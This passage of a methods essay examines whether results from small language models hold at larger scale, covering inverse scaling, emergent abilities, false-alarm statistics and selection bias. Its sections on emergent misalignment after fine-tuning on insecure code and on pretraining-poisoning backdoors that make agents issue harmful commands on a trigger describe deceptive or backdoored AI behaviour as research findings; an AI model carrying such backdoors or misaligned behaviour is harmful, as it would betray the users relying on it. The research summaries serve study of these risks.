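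An improving trend can also reverse at larger scale. One winning task tells the model to ignore any instructions inside the text it is copying. Many model families improved on it up to about 10²¹ FLOPs of training compute and then declined, apparently because they had become better at following instructions, including the ones they were supposed to ignore. Hugging Face's standard test run uses 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is below that turning point, so a team using such runs could have seen only the improvement.

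### The prompt is part of the trend

When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the scaling curves became U-shaped or flat for the four tasks on which larger models had still been doing worse. When the example also spelled out its reasoning, PaLM's scores on NeQA were 53.7, 52.7, 69.3 and 89.0, from the smallest model to the largest. The models were the same, so the downward trend had depended on the prompt.

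*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes a similar argument about standard benchmarks. Across 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, small models did better than large ones on 115 of 1,485 problems (7.7%), by an average of 28 points. When Hakim gave seven of the models these problems again and asked for brief answers, the small models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15, almost entirely because the large models improved. The large models moved ahead on two of the five benchmarks, GSM8K and a set of science questions from MMLU.

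Hakim concludes that long answers lead large models into mistakes. That may be true, but the experiment exaggerates the effect. Hakim picked problems on which large models had done badly, so part of their original gap with small models is probably bad luck, and almost any change of prompt would have narrowed it. The two reversals are also based on just 13 and 11 problems. Testing the brief prompt on problems chosen without looking at the scores would give a fairer estimate.

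### How many benchmarks follow a smooth curve?

The contest went looking for exceptions, so it cannot show how common they are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, took 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and checked how each task's score changed as the models' loss improved. They counted a task as predictable if its scores stayed close to the curve

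y = a·exp(c·x) + b

where y is the score, x is the loss on some held-out text, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the data. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this standard. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to follow or showed no trend at all.

Even a clean curve can depend on which text researchers use to measure loss. To compare models pretrained on different data, researchers need to measure loss on the same text, and the choice of text is somewhat arbitrary. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models pretrained on a dataset called RedPajama appeared to improve faster than models pretrained on another dataset, C4, when researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the models pretrained on C4 appeared to improve faster.

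Suppose two models both score 60 on a reading test and have the same loss on web text, but one of them trained on far more code. They share a point on a graph of score against web-text loss. If the graph uses code loss instead, the model that trained on more code moves to a lower loss, and the other seems to get the same score despite a worse loss. A team that extended the trend on each graph could reach opposite conclusions about which training data is better for reading, even though both graphs show the same two models.

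The experimental setup can also affect whether a clear trend appears. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those from Magnusson and colleagues' DataDecide models on the ten tasks that both studies used. CommonsenseQA gave a clean curve in DataDecide but an irregular one in Gadre's study, which offered fewer answer choices and differed in other ways. BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too similar, but it did show one in Gadre's study, where the losses covered a wider range.

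The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and one set of models, and the researchers say better methods might raise it. It is compatible with the case for well-tuned small models, which Lourie and Cho went on to make a year later. That case relies on models with equal loss having equal abilities, which can be true even if an ability improves unevenly as loss falls. But the 39% result does mean that a team should check a benchmark's trend before extending it, and that a trend someone else published may not appear in the team's own setup.

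### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

Some of the irregular tasks showed the sudden jump associated with emergent abilities, and researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. Some hold that large models acquire abilities that smaller ones lack, while others hold that models improve gradually and that the jump comes from how researchers score them.

The second argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long and a benchmark gives credit only if all ten are right, which is called exact match. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. Now take five invented models, each with ten times the training compute of the one before:

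| Model | Accuracy per token | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

Accuracy per token rises by the same amount from each model to the next. But on a 100-question benchmark scored by exact match, the first two models would most likely get no answers right, the third about three, and the fifth about 35. Someone looking only at these scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly.

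The same calculation shows how a team could miss a useful change by testing it on a small model. Suppose some new training data raises accuracy per token by 3 points at every size. Exact match then rises from 0.6% to 1.0% in the second model and from 34.9% to 48.4% in the fifth. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the team would need more than 8,000 questions for the second model but only about 200 for the fifth, even ignoring the variation between training runs. With a few hundred questions, the team would probably fail to detect the improvement in the smaller model and drop the data.

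A null result from a model that scores close to zero is very weak evidence that a change doesn't work. The result is more informative if the small model can already do part of the task, or if the team shows that another change known to help raises the score.

The calculation proves that a metric can produce a jump, but it doesn't prove that all jumps arise this way. Lourie and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who found that a different metric can sometimes remove the jump, and Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that some abilities remain "stubbornly emergent". A gradual measure must also track the ability being studied. In DataDecide, the probability of the correct answer did this for programming but not for mathematics. If a model is useful only when it gets the whole answer right, its usefulness really does jump, even if its accuracy on individual tokens improves gradually.

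A finer metric would not have predicted the recovery on Hindsight Neglect either. As far as anyone can tell, the 8-billion-parameter model was doing something other than judging odds, so the scoring was not hiding gradual improvement at that skill.

### Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

The same difficulties arise with dangerous behaviour as with test scores. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" means that bad behaviour spreads beyond the training task, not that it increases suddenly with model size.

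In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) examined how misalignment caused by fine-tuning varies with model size. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They also fine-tuned a second copy of each on secure code, so that they could subtract any damage that fine-tuning does regardless of content, and repeated everything with a second seed. Only Qwen3-235B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned with both seeds. Three other models did so with one seed. Including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and misalignment was 0.67. With reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90.

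These results suggest that someone who tested insecure code only on small models would miss the problem. It is less clear that size is the cause. Schreiber and Goldstein say that models above 200 billion parameters drive the correlation for code, but only four data points are that large, and two of them are versions of the same DeepSeek model. The size of GPT-4o is an outside estimate. Both consistently misaligned open models also use a mixture of experts, and the researchers counted all their parameters, not just the ones active for each token.

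Differences between model sizes could also come partly from overtraining. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after 8 of its 40 training steps, and its misalignment appeared only after that. If larger models learn faster, the same 40 steps give them more training after they have learned the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default learning rate, it still learned nearly all of the task, with about three-quarters less misalignment.

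A second study found no clear relationship with size. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. If a model misbehaves at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, their measure is

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

or the share of the possible worsening that took place. A model that goes from 20% to 60% has a Δ of 0.5. The averages over all datasets and behaviours were:

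| Model | Parameters | Average Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |

Comparisons within a model family are the most useful because the models have more in common. Tripling the size of Gemma 3 made almost no difference, and quadrupling the size of Qwen3 slightly lowered the average. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8 may be an artifact of the fine-tuning method. Domingues and colleagues used a method that adjusts a small set of added parameters, and in most of this model's layers it did not change the part that carries information between tokens.

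The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the largest model in the second has 70 billion parameters, well below the size at which insecure code had a consistent effect in the first. But the second study rules out the idea that smaller models are generally safe from emergent misalignment, since a 14-billion-parameter model changed the most. That study used one seed per combination, so we can't tell how much of the difference between any two of its models is due to chance.

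Domingues and colleagues also show that a null result can depend on which questions researchers ask. Models fine-tuned on insecure code had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions that most studies use, but on the longer test the same models had become noticeably more discriminatory (Δ = 0.18).

Other null results come from the training setup. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on data that had caused broad misalignment in earlier work. Only one showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. The researchers had mixed ordinary chat data into the training and concluded that this suppressed the effect. Someone who saw only these six models might have attributed the lack of misalignment to their size.

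### Poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents in a model's training data to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data. This would make large models harder to attack, because they train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters to test a backdoor that makes a model write gibberish after a trigger. They used three seeds for each combination of model size, amount of clean data and number of poisoned documents. The backdoor worked at all four sizes with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

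For the 600-million-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training tokens. Someone who had tested only that size could have reported either figure, because the two are equivalent at a single size. At 13 billion parameters they are very different, since 0.0035% would be about 5,400 documents. The larger runs showed that 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the tokens, were still enough. The small experiment was a good guide to the large model only if its result was stated as a number of documents, and it could not have shown whether to use the number or the percentage.

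Souly and colleagues also found that during fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their percentage of the data, even when the clean data increased a hundredfold. They limited their claim to simple behaviours and did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the further training that companies give a model before release.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) did test that with a more complicated behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The table shows how often the trigger led the agent to issue a harmful command at least once in 32 attempts.

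| Parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

One study found that model size made little difference and the other found that it made a large difference, although both kept the number of poisoned documents the same as models grew. The results most likely differ because the studies measured different things. Souly and colleagues measured the backdoor during and just after pretraining, when it was far above their threshold for success at every model size. Hu and colleagues measured what remained after further training, and suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association. Both findings could be true, in which case larger models would be no harder to poison than smaller ones, but the effects of the poisoning would be harder to remove.

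Allowing 32 attempts makes the rates look high. An attack that works 1% of the time per attempt works at least once in 32 attempts about 28% of the time. This affects all three model sizes, so it does not explain the increase. A team that tested only the 0.6-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger would have found a success rate of 2.1% and might have concluded that ordinary post-training largely solves the problem. Hu and colleagues expect the risk to be at least as severe in the much larger models that companies deploy. But they tested models only up to 4 billion parameters, and one of their two measures is already near its maximum.

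### The same score for different reasons

A small model may fail to show a behaviour because it is unable to perform it. This was true of the first two models in the exact-match example and of the smaller relatives of Chinchilla that could not answer multiple-choice questions. Such failures provide almost no information about whether the behaviour will appear in a large model. A researcher can check whether a model is unable to perform the behaviour by making the task easier, such as by including a solved example in the prompt or giving partial credit for incomplete answers.

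A small model may also show the right behaviour for a reason that will not hold at larger sizes, which is harder to notice because the behaviour looks correct. The 1-billion-parameter PaLM model scored 92.6% on Resisting Correction, better than the model 540 times its size, but it is unlikely to be better at following instructions. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models predict the usual wording of a sentence more strongly, so a small model may copy a typo because it is less likely to predict the corrected version.

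Modus Tollens, a logic task from the same contest, is a more extreme case. The 1-billion-parameter model got every question right, and the 8-billion-parameter model got every question wrong. The correct answer was always "yes", so the smaller model could have scored 100% by saying "yes" to everything. Adding questions whose answer is "no" would have shown whether it did. For Hindsight Neglect, the equivalent check is to compare bets whose outcome matches the odds with bets whose outcome doesn't.

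Domingues and colleagues score deception and several other behaviours against a reference answer, so a model that has only become worse at answering questions can appear to have become dishonest. Ministral 3, the most misaligned model in their study, lost 6.7 percentage points on general ability tests during fine-tuning, and they warn that part of its misalignment score may reflect this loss. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma model lost almost as much but was only moderately misaligned, so lost ability cannot be the whole explanation. If fine-tuning tends to reduce ability more in small models than in large ones, a flat trend across sizes could hide a real increase in misalignment, because more of the small models' bad answers would come from lost ability rather than a change in behaviour.

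## How often small-model findings are false alarms

When a team tests many changes on 1-billion-parameter models, the number of promising ones that fail at 90 billion depends partly on how accurate the small test is and partly on how many of the tested changes were good to begin with.

### Two rates that are easy to confuse

The false-positive rate is the chance that a change looks good in the small model if it would not help the target model. The false-alarm share is the proportion of good-looking changes that would not help the target model. People often quote one as if it were the other.

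Suppose a team tries 100 changes, 10 of which would help at 90 billion parameters. Its small-model test catches 80% of the useful changes and wrongly passes 20% of the rest.

| | Would help at 90 billion | Would not help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the small test | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Fails the small test | 2 | 72 | 74 |

The false-positive rate is 20% (18 of 90), but the false-alarm share is 69% (18 of 26). If 50 of the 100 changes were useful, the same test would pass 40 useful changes and 10 useless ones, and the false-alarm share would be only 20%. In general,

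false-alarm share = f(1 − u) / [f(1 − u) + su]

where u is the proportion of candidates that are useful, s is the proportion of useful ones that the test catches, and f is the false-positive rate.

A team can estimate f by running the small test on changes it knows are useless, but it rarely knows u. u is probably low for a training recipe that engineers have been improving for years, because they have already adopted the obvious improvements.

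### Testing again at a middle size

The team could retest the 26 survivors at 8 billion parameters. If the second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, on average 6.4 of the 8 useful changes and 3.6 of the 18 useless ones will pass. The share of false alarms would then fall from 69% to 36%.

Errors at neighbouring sizes are seldom independent, though. Some useless changes pass the small test by luck, and a retest will usually expose them. Others do help small models, and if the benefit fades slowly with size, they will probably pass at 8 billion parameters too and fail only at 90 billion. A badly tuned baseline or a bug in shared code can also bias both tests in the same direction. Suppose half of the 18 false alarms are real small-model effects that pass the middle test 80% of the time. Then nine useless changes pass it instead of 3.6, and the false-alarm share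 is 58%.

Testing a medium-sized model helps most when the result reverses at a size not far above the small model's. In one of Wang and Kanamori's repetition experiments, on text derived from Wikipedia, 36 passes over the data worked better than 24 at 35 million parameters, but 24 passes were better by 0.139 nats at 80 million.

### What published figures measure

The 80% decision accuracy in DataDecide does not translate directly into a false-alarm share of 20%, because guessing would already score 50% and the measure counts picking the slightly worse of two nearly equal datasets the same as picking a much worse dataset. The 25 datasets form 300 pairs. In a hypothetical case where small models ranked 180 pairs perfectly and guessed on 120 near ties, their decision accuracy would be 80%, and most of their mistakes would hardly matter. DataDecide found that decisions were better when the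 datasets' scores were widely spread and varied little between runs.

Decision accuracy also treats the two datasets in a pair alike, but a developer usually compares a candidate with the dataset already in use. If the current dataset is better than 90% of the candidates, and the small model is right 80% of the time whichever dataset is better, 69% of the candidates it prefers are again false alarms. The real figure would probably be lower, because a very good dataset should beat most candidates by a clear margin.

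PaLM's scores fell and then rose as model size increased on six of the eleven contest tasks, but that 55% is not a general rate of false alarms either. Wei and colleagues tested only prize winners, which the organisers had chosen partly for how strongly performance fell with size.

Selection can also make small-model findings look too reliable. All ten alignment methods that Chen, Wen and Kirchner carried over to larger models kept working, but they had picked a leading method for each behaviour. Ten successes are also too few to rule out frequent failure. If a quarter of such methods failed, all ten would still succeed about 6% of the time.

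A team that tests all its changes together learns even less about how many of them work. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent run 700 experiments over two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Applying all 20 to a somewhat larger model cut its training time by 11%, but that reduction could have come from all 20 changes or from only five of them.

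### Errors that have nothing to do with scale

Some findings that appear to fail in large models would also fail if another team tested them at the original size. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 published changes to the transformer in a single codebase, using a model of about 220 million parameters. They reported that many of the changes brought no improvement, and suggested that some might depend on details of the code or task they were developed for.

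In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with 19 newer changes. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the same data with the same settings and compared their average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unmodified baseline had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points. Six of the 19 changes beat the baseline by more than twice that.

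Some of those six could have passed by chance. If none of the 19 changes had any effect and each had a 5% chance of passing, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. The researchers therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, and only two changes passed. Softpick, which sets weak attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalization layers, gained 0.7.

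Even these two results are less certain than the corrected figures suggest, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. The evidence is better for Softpick, because all three of its runs, each with a different seed, beat all three baseline runs. HybridNorm had only one run at this size.

They then trained some of the models at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm's training broke down with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. Softpick and six other changes that had scored above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters still did at 3 billion.

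This seems to be the closest anyone has come to measuring the share of false alarms across many findings, but that share depends on which changes one counts. One of the two changes that passed the corrected threshold failed at the larger size (50%), as did one of the six that passed the uncorrected threshold (17%). The larger model was only 2.5 times the size of the smaller one, and the researchers chose the 19 changes by hand. They also kept the settings fixed, so HybridNorm might have worked at the larger size with retuning.

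The seven comparisons at 3 billion parameters could share an error, because Zhao and colleagues trained the baseline only once. An unlucky baseline run would have made all seven changes look better than they were. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the whole result, though, because the smallest gain was 0.9 points, more than four times the standard deviation they had measured at 1.2 billion parameters.

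Companies' reports cannot be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, because they rarely isolate the changes they describe. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, used AI models to analyze a random sample of 40 reports on open models. The reports made 73 claims about new architectures or training methods. Only 19 of these came with a comparison that changed just the claimed feature, and only 4 of the 40 reports mentioned more than one training run. The other 54 claims may be true, but without a clear initial result, nobody can count how many held up in a larger test.

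### When the analysis changes the finding

Findings about mechanisms can also depend on the analysis settings. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether competent analysts studying the same model with the same software would reach the same conclusion. The model was the 12-layer GPT-2 small, and the task was the one about names, where the correct continuation is "Mary".

Mahale varied seven choices, including how to disable a component and how to score the result, and took every option from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a claim about its size and whether it was mainly in the early, middle or late layers.

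The claims differed for 73.2% of pairs of combinations. The most common claim (41% of the total) was that the circuit was large and mainly in the early layers. The second most common (28%) was that it was small and mainly in the late layers. Using a single scoring method throughout reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only the main layers of circuits of equal size, the claims differed for 27% of pairs. Circuits of equal size also agreed more often than randomly chosen ones, so the analyses detect something about the model. The 73.2% also depends on the mix of combinations, since just over half of those that produced a circuit used the same scoring method.

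None of these percentages measures the share of findings that are false alarms. When two analyses disagree, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but the study cannot show which. It also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has planned a replication on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model but has not run it. In practice, if one team maps a circuit in a small model and another maps it in a large model with different settings, they could mistake a difference in method for an effect of size.

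In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 186 claims from 50 papers. They judged that 53.5% could be read as going beyond what the method supports, such as calling some components "the circuit" because disabling them changed the behaviour. This figure measures wording, and the researchers warn against citing it as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy.

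### Separating real reversals from chance

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) worked out how to limit false discoveries when comparing model sizes. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, they asked whether larger versions of Google's BERT model did better on every test question or only on average. They pretrained five sizes of BERT with ten seeds each, then fine-tuned every model five times per task, which gave them 50 models of each size per task.

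Comparing only one pair of models would have been misleading. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest BERT model was wrong on 4.5% of the questions that the next size down got right. But two models of the same size that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of questions, despite having almost identical overall accuracy.

Zhong and colleagues therefore calculated how often each size got each question right across all its runs. To see how many apparent losses chance alone would produce, they formed two mixed groups, each half small models and half large ones. Any difference between the mixed groups must be due to chance. They proved that, on average, the following holds for any threshold t:

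share of questions on which the larger model is truly worse ≥ D(t) − D′(t)

D(t) is the share of questions on which the larger model's accuracy appears to be lower by at least t, and D′(t) is the same share for the two mixed groups. If the larger model is at least as good on a question, a loss of at least t should appear in the mixed groups at least as often as in the real comparison.

Accuracy fell by at least 40 percentage points on 4.22% of questions between the smallest and largest models, compared with 0.35% for the mixed groups. So the larger model was truly worse on at least 3.9% of questions, although its overall accuracy was 10 points higher. Faulty questions explain some of these losses. One of the researchers checked a sample without knowing which questions had the largest losses, and found the official answer clearly correct for 66% of those questions and 86% of the others.

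The study also supports the point about shared errors. The estimate was 6% when the researchers treated all 50 runs as independent, but 4% when they combined the five runs from each pretrained model. Among questions with similar accuracy in the middle model, those that had improved up to that size also tended to improve at the next, and this correlation was stronger when the sizes were closer together. These correlations are across test questions, not recipe changes, but they give reason to doubt that a test at a neighbouring size is fully independent evidence.

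### Missed effects

In the worked example, the small test also rejects 2 of the 10 useful changes. These are only 3% of the 74 changes it rejects, so a team that spot-checked a few rejects would probably find neither. If 50 of the 100 candidates were useful, the test would miss 10 of them, which would be 20% of its 50 rejects. In the original example, adding the independent test at a middle size lowers the false-alarm share but raises the expected number of missed useful changes from 2 to 3.6 out of 10.

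The Tencent experiments show how many promising changes a strict threshold can rule out. Six of the changes that did better than the baseline at 3 billion parameters had failed the corrected threshold at 1.2 billion. One of them, a combination of two common modifications, QK-Norm and GeGLU, was only 0.3 points ahead of the baseline in the smaller model, well within the noise. In the larger model it was 1.7 points ahead, the best result of all. A team that trusted only the corrected results would have kept one change that worked and one that broke training, and dropped six that probably helped.

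*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) measures this trade-off for audits that look for types of question a language model often gets wrong. The researchers shuffled the model's errors at random 50,000 times, so any pattern the audit found had to be false. On one benchmark, the audit found at least one false pattern in 9.8% of shuffles, and a check on fresh data reduced this to 3.7%. But when they planted a real pattern that raised the error rate by 5 to 15 percentage points, the audit rarely confirmed it. A team could calibrate its small-model test the same way, by shuffling which runs are labeled "changed" and counting how often the test finds a difference.

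Missed effects can also come from a real difference between small and large models. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that tuned image classifiers. Turning off mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy by 0.68 points in a 5.8-million-parameter model, but turning it on raised accuracy by 0.77 points in a 22-million-parameter model. The agent had carried its old settings over to the larger model and rechecked them only after a person prompted it. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of image instead of 10, which may matter more than its size.

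It is often hard to tell whether an effect is missing from small models or just hard to find there. Earlier research reported that a large model writing rhyming verse represents a planned word at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) looked for this in open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. It reproduced the shape of the original behavioural curve but could not find the planned words at the line break. The mechanism may need a larger model, the paper's tools may have missed it, or the original description may not apply to other models. The paper proposes searching for the smallest model in which the full result appears.

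AttnRes, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, may have a benefit that small-model experiments miss. Zhao and colleagues found that it reduced performance by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and 6.7 at 3 billion. The Kimi Team, which invented it, reports benefits in a large mixture-of-experts model. That model was both larger and of a different type, so the conflicting results do not prove that size is responsible.

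### The study that would measure the rate

Nobody appears to have measured a general false-alarm rate for small-model findings. A study could do so by listing all the changes that a group of teams tested on small models over some period, then drawing separate random samples of those that passed and those that failed. It would need the sample of failures to estimate missed effects.

The researchers would need to decide in advance how large a gain counts as helping. They would then repeat each small experiment with new seeds to separate lucky results from real small-model effects. They would also test every sampled change at a middle size and at the target size. At each size, they would need to tune the baseline as much as the changed version.

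Researchers should also train every target model at least twice. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, explain why one yes-or-no verdict per finding is not enough. Suppose half of all findings hold up in a single large test. Each finding might have a 50% chance of passing any test, or half might always pass and half never pass. One test per finding cannot distinguish these cases, however many findings there are. With two tests per finding, the verdicts would agree about half the time in the first case and every time in the second.

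Buzbas and Devezer conclude that replication rates cannot reliably separate sound results from unsound ones. An average replication rate could still be useful to a developer if it came from a well-defined list of similar changes, but a rate for optimizers might not apply to datasets or circuits. The study should therefore report each kind of finding separately, and give the size of each effect as well as whether it replicated.

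About 100 changes that passed would be enough to estimate the false-alarm share to within 10 percentage points. Adding 100 rejected changes and running each change twice would bring the study to 400 target runs. At 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, those runs would take about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, or 6% of the compute for Meta's largest Llama 3 model. At 90 billion parameters, they would take about ten times as much compute as that model. The estimate of missed effects would also be rough. If 3% of rejected changes were useful, a sample of 100 would contain about three of them, which is enough to distinguish a rate of 3% from 20%, but not from 5%.

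## Can a debugging run count as evidence?

To count false alarms, researchers would need to know which small-model results were originally meant as claims, which is often unclear. For example, a team might train a tiny model to check its code, notice that one option scored higher, and months later report that score as a finding.

Strictly speaking, a debugging run is evidence only that the code, data and measurements work. Engineers keep it short, often give it an easy task, and change it as soon as something looks wrong. If they use its score to decide what to try next, it also becomes a search run, and that score is no longer a fair test of the choice they based on it.

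### What a dry run can show

In *Taming Scylla*, Villmow (2026) is unusually open about these limits. Villmow built software to compare seven ways of setting up Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a minimal prompt to a version with 61 add-on skills and 44 helper agents. To check the software, Villmow ran each setup once on the trivial task of writing a script that prints "Hello, World!". All seven passed, and three AI judges gave them average scores between 0.943 and 0.983 out of 1.

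According to Villmow, the debugging run shows little beyond the software working from end to end. One run per setup gives no estimate of noise, a single odd run could reverse any comparison, and the task is too easy to separate good setups from bad ones. The paper still draws lessons from the scores. The abstract suggests that a more complex setup does not always improve quality, and the discussion advises developers to match the setup to the difficulty of the task. Both may be true, but the most complex setup was only 0.04 points behind the best, and two judges scoring the same script differed by about that much on average.

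The most expensive setup cost 3.8 times as much as the cheapest, but the order of the runs may explain the difference. The cheapest setup started only after five others had finished, and it was cheap mainly because it added little new text to the cache, where the provider keeps text it has already processed. It may have reused what the earlier runs had stored. Repeating the runs in a random order would show whether it did.

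The three tiers in the customer-service study *CARE* support increasingly broad conclusions:

| Tier | What the team runs | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixture smoke | The simulated environment with a substitute agent | The environment is internally consistent |
| Live smoke | The real model and tools on a few cases | The parts work together on those cases |
| Live end-to-end | The real system on a frozen set of scenarios | The system is acceptable within that set |

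A debugging run can be much stronger evidence of failure than of success. One training method in *CARE* produced a model that called tools continuously, which a single-case smoke test was enough to reject. Another method produced a model that handed customers to a human in its first reply. That model still passed 15.1% of the simulated cases, so it could have passed a single-case test.

### The best of many noisy runs

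Selection bias, the tendency to pick lucky runs, can inflate the winning score in a search. Suppose the twelve proportions of mathematical text in the earlier example are equally good, so that every model would average 50 points on a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1 point due to chance. If the team trains one model per proportion and reports the best score, that score will be about 51.6 on average. If the team then retrains the winner with a new seed, the expected score is 50.

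The exaggeration grows with the number of options, although more and more slowly:

| Equally good options, one run each | Average exaggeration of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 points |
| 12 | 1.6 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |
| 700 | 3.1 points |

Averaging four seeds per option would halve the noise and so halve the exaggeration, but the team would have to train four times as many models.

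In a real search, some options are better than others. If true quality varies between options with standard deviation τ, and chance adds noise with standard deviation σ, then for bell-shaped distributions

expected true lead = observed lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where both leads are over the average option. With τ and σ both equal to 1 point, the best of twelve options will appear to lead by about 2.3 points but will really lead by about 1.15. The search has found something useful, and its score exaggerates the benefit by a factor of two.

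*CARE* has this problem to a small degree. Its researchers compared four versions of their final training method and deployed the one with the highest combined score, 96.07. They report that same score as the finished model's result, so it is probably a little too high. The runner-up scored 95.80 and had 14 confirmed bad conversations out of roughly 560, against 11 for the deployed version. The researchers warn against treating gaps of a few cases as real differences. Their main comparison is more reliable. The new model's rate of bad conversations was 1.97%, against 4.60% for the commercial model it was meant to replace, and choosing the best of four versions is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. When they tested both models with real customers, satisfaction did not differ significantly.

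### Why cheap runs are worth keeping

Runs that a team did not design as tests still provide a lot of information. Debugging runs show how long training takes, how often it crashes and roughly how noisy the scores are. Search runs show which options are probably bad, which can save other teams from trying them.

In practice, a team can therefore keep debugging runs as weak evidence, provided it discloses all of them and confirms anything important on fresh data or new seeds. Disclosure matters because the strength of the evidence depends on how many options the team tried. In the example above, a lead of 1.6 points would be fairly good evidence if the team had tried two options, but with twelve, chance alone would produce a lead that large. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, so the team also needs a confirming run that played no part in the choice.

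Some debugging runs can count as full evidence. Suppose a team plans to train a fixed design with ten seeds and uses the first run to check that the code works. If nothing breaks and the team changes nothing, that run counts as much as the other nine. But the team has to decide beforehand that it will discard the run only for a technical fault. If it would have blamed a bug for a disappointing score but accepted a good one, the run is biased even though nobody changed the code.

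It also helps to choose a claim that a small pilot can support. *CausalVerify* (2026) tests whether language models can carry out causal analyses from start to finish. The researchers first tested one model on six of their 23 cases. They reported the step at which each analysis succeeded or failed, and gave no success rate. Two successes out of six, for instance, would be compatible with a true success rate between 4% and 78%. But one case is enough to show that an analysis can fail because the model's code crashes.

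### Keeping the runs apart

The separation takes some discipline but not a large budget. In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Renor (2026) tested whether a simple memory aid would help a coding agent fix problems in real software. The agent, based on Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, loses its earlier findings when its conversation gets too long and has to be shortened. The aid automatically shows the agent its latest finding.

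Renor first checked the code on a few tasks outside the test set and found three bugs that would each have produced plausible but wrong results. One bug would have caused agents working on different tasks at the same time to share their notes. Renor also gave the test system the correct fix for each of 129 tasks. It accepted only 37 of them, mostly because software was missing or incompatible. After repairs, it accepted 105. Without this check, most tasks would have counted as failures however good the agent was.

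The checks also changed the experiment. The original plan was for the agent to write its own notes, but it never wrote any in six trial runs, so Renor switched to automatic reminders, a fallback from the written plan. This is a proper use of a debugging run because the main test used other tasks. But it changes the claim, since the study no longer tests memory that the agent writes for itself.

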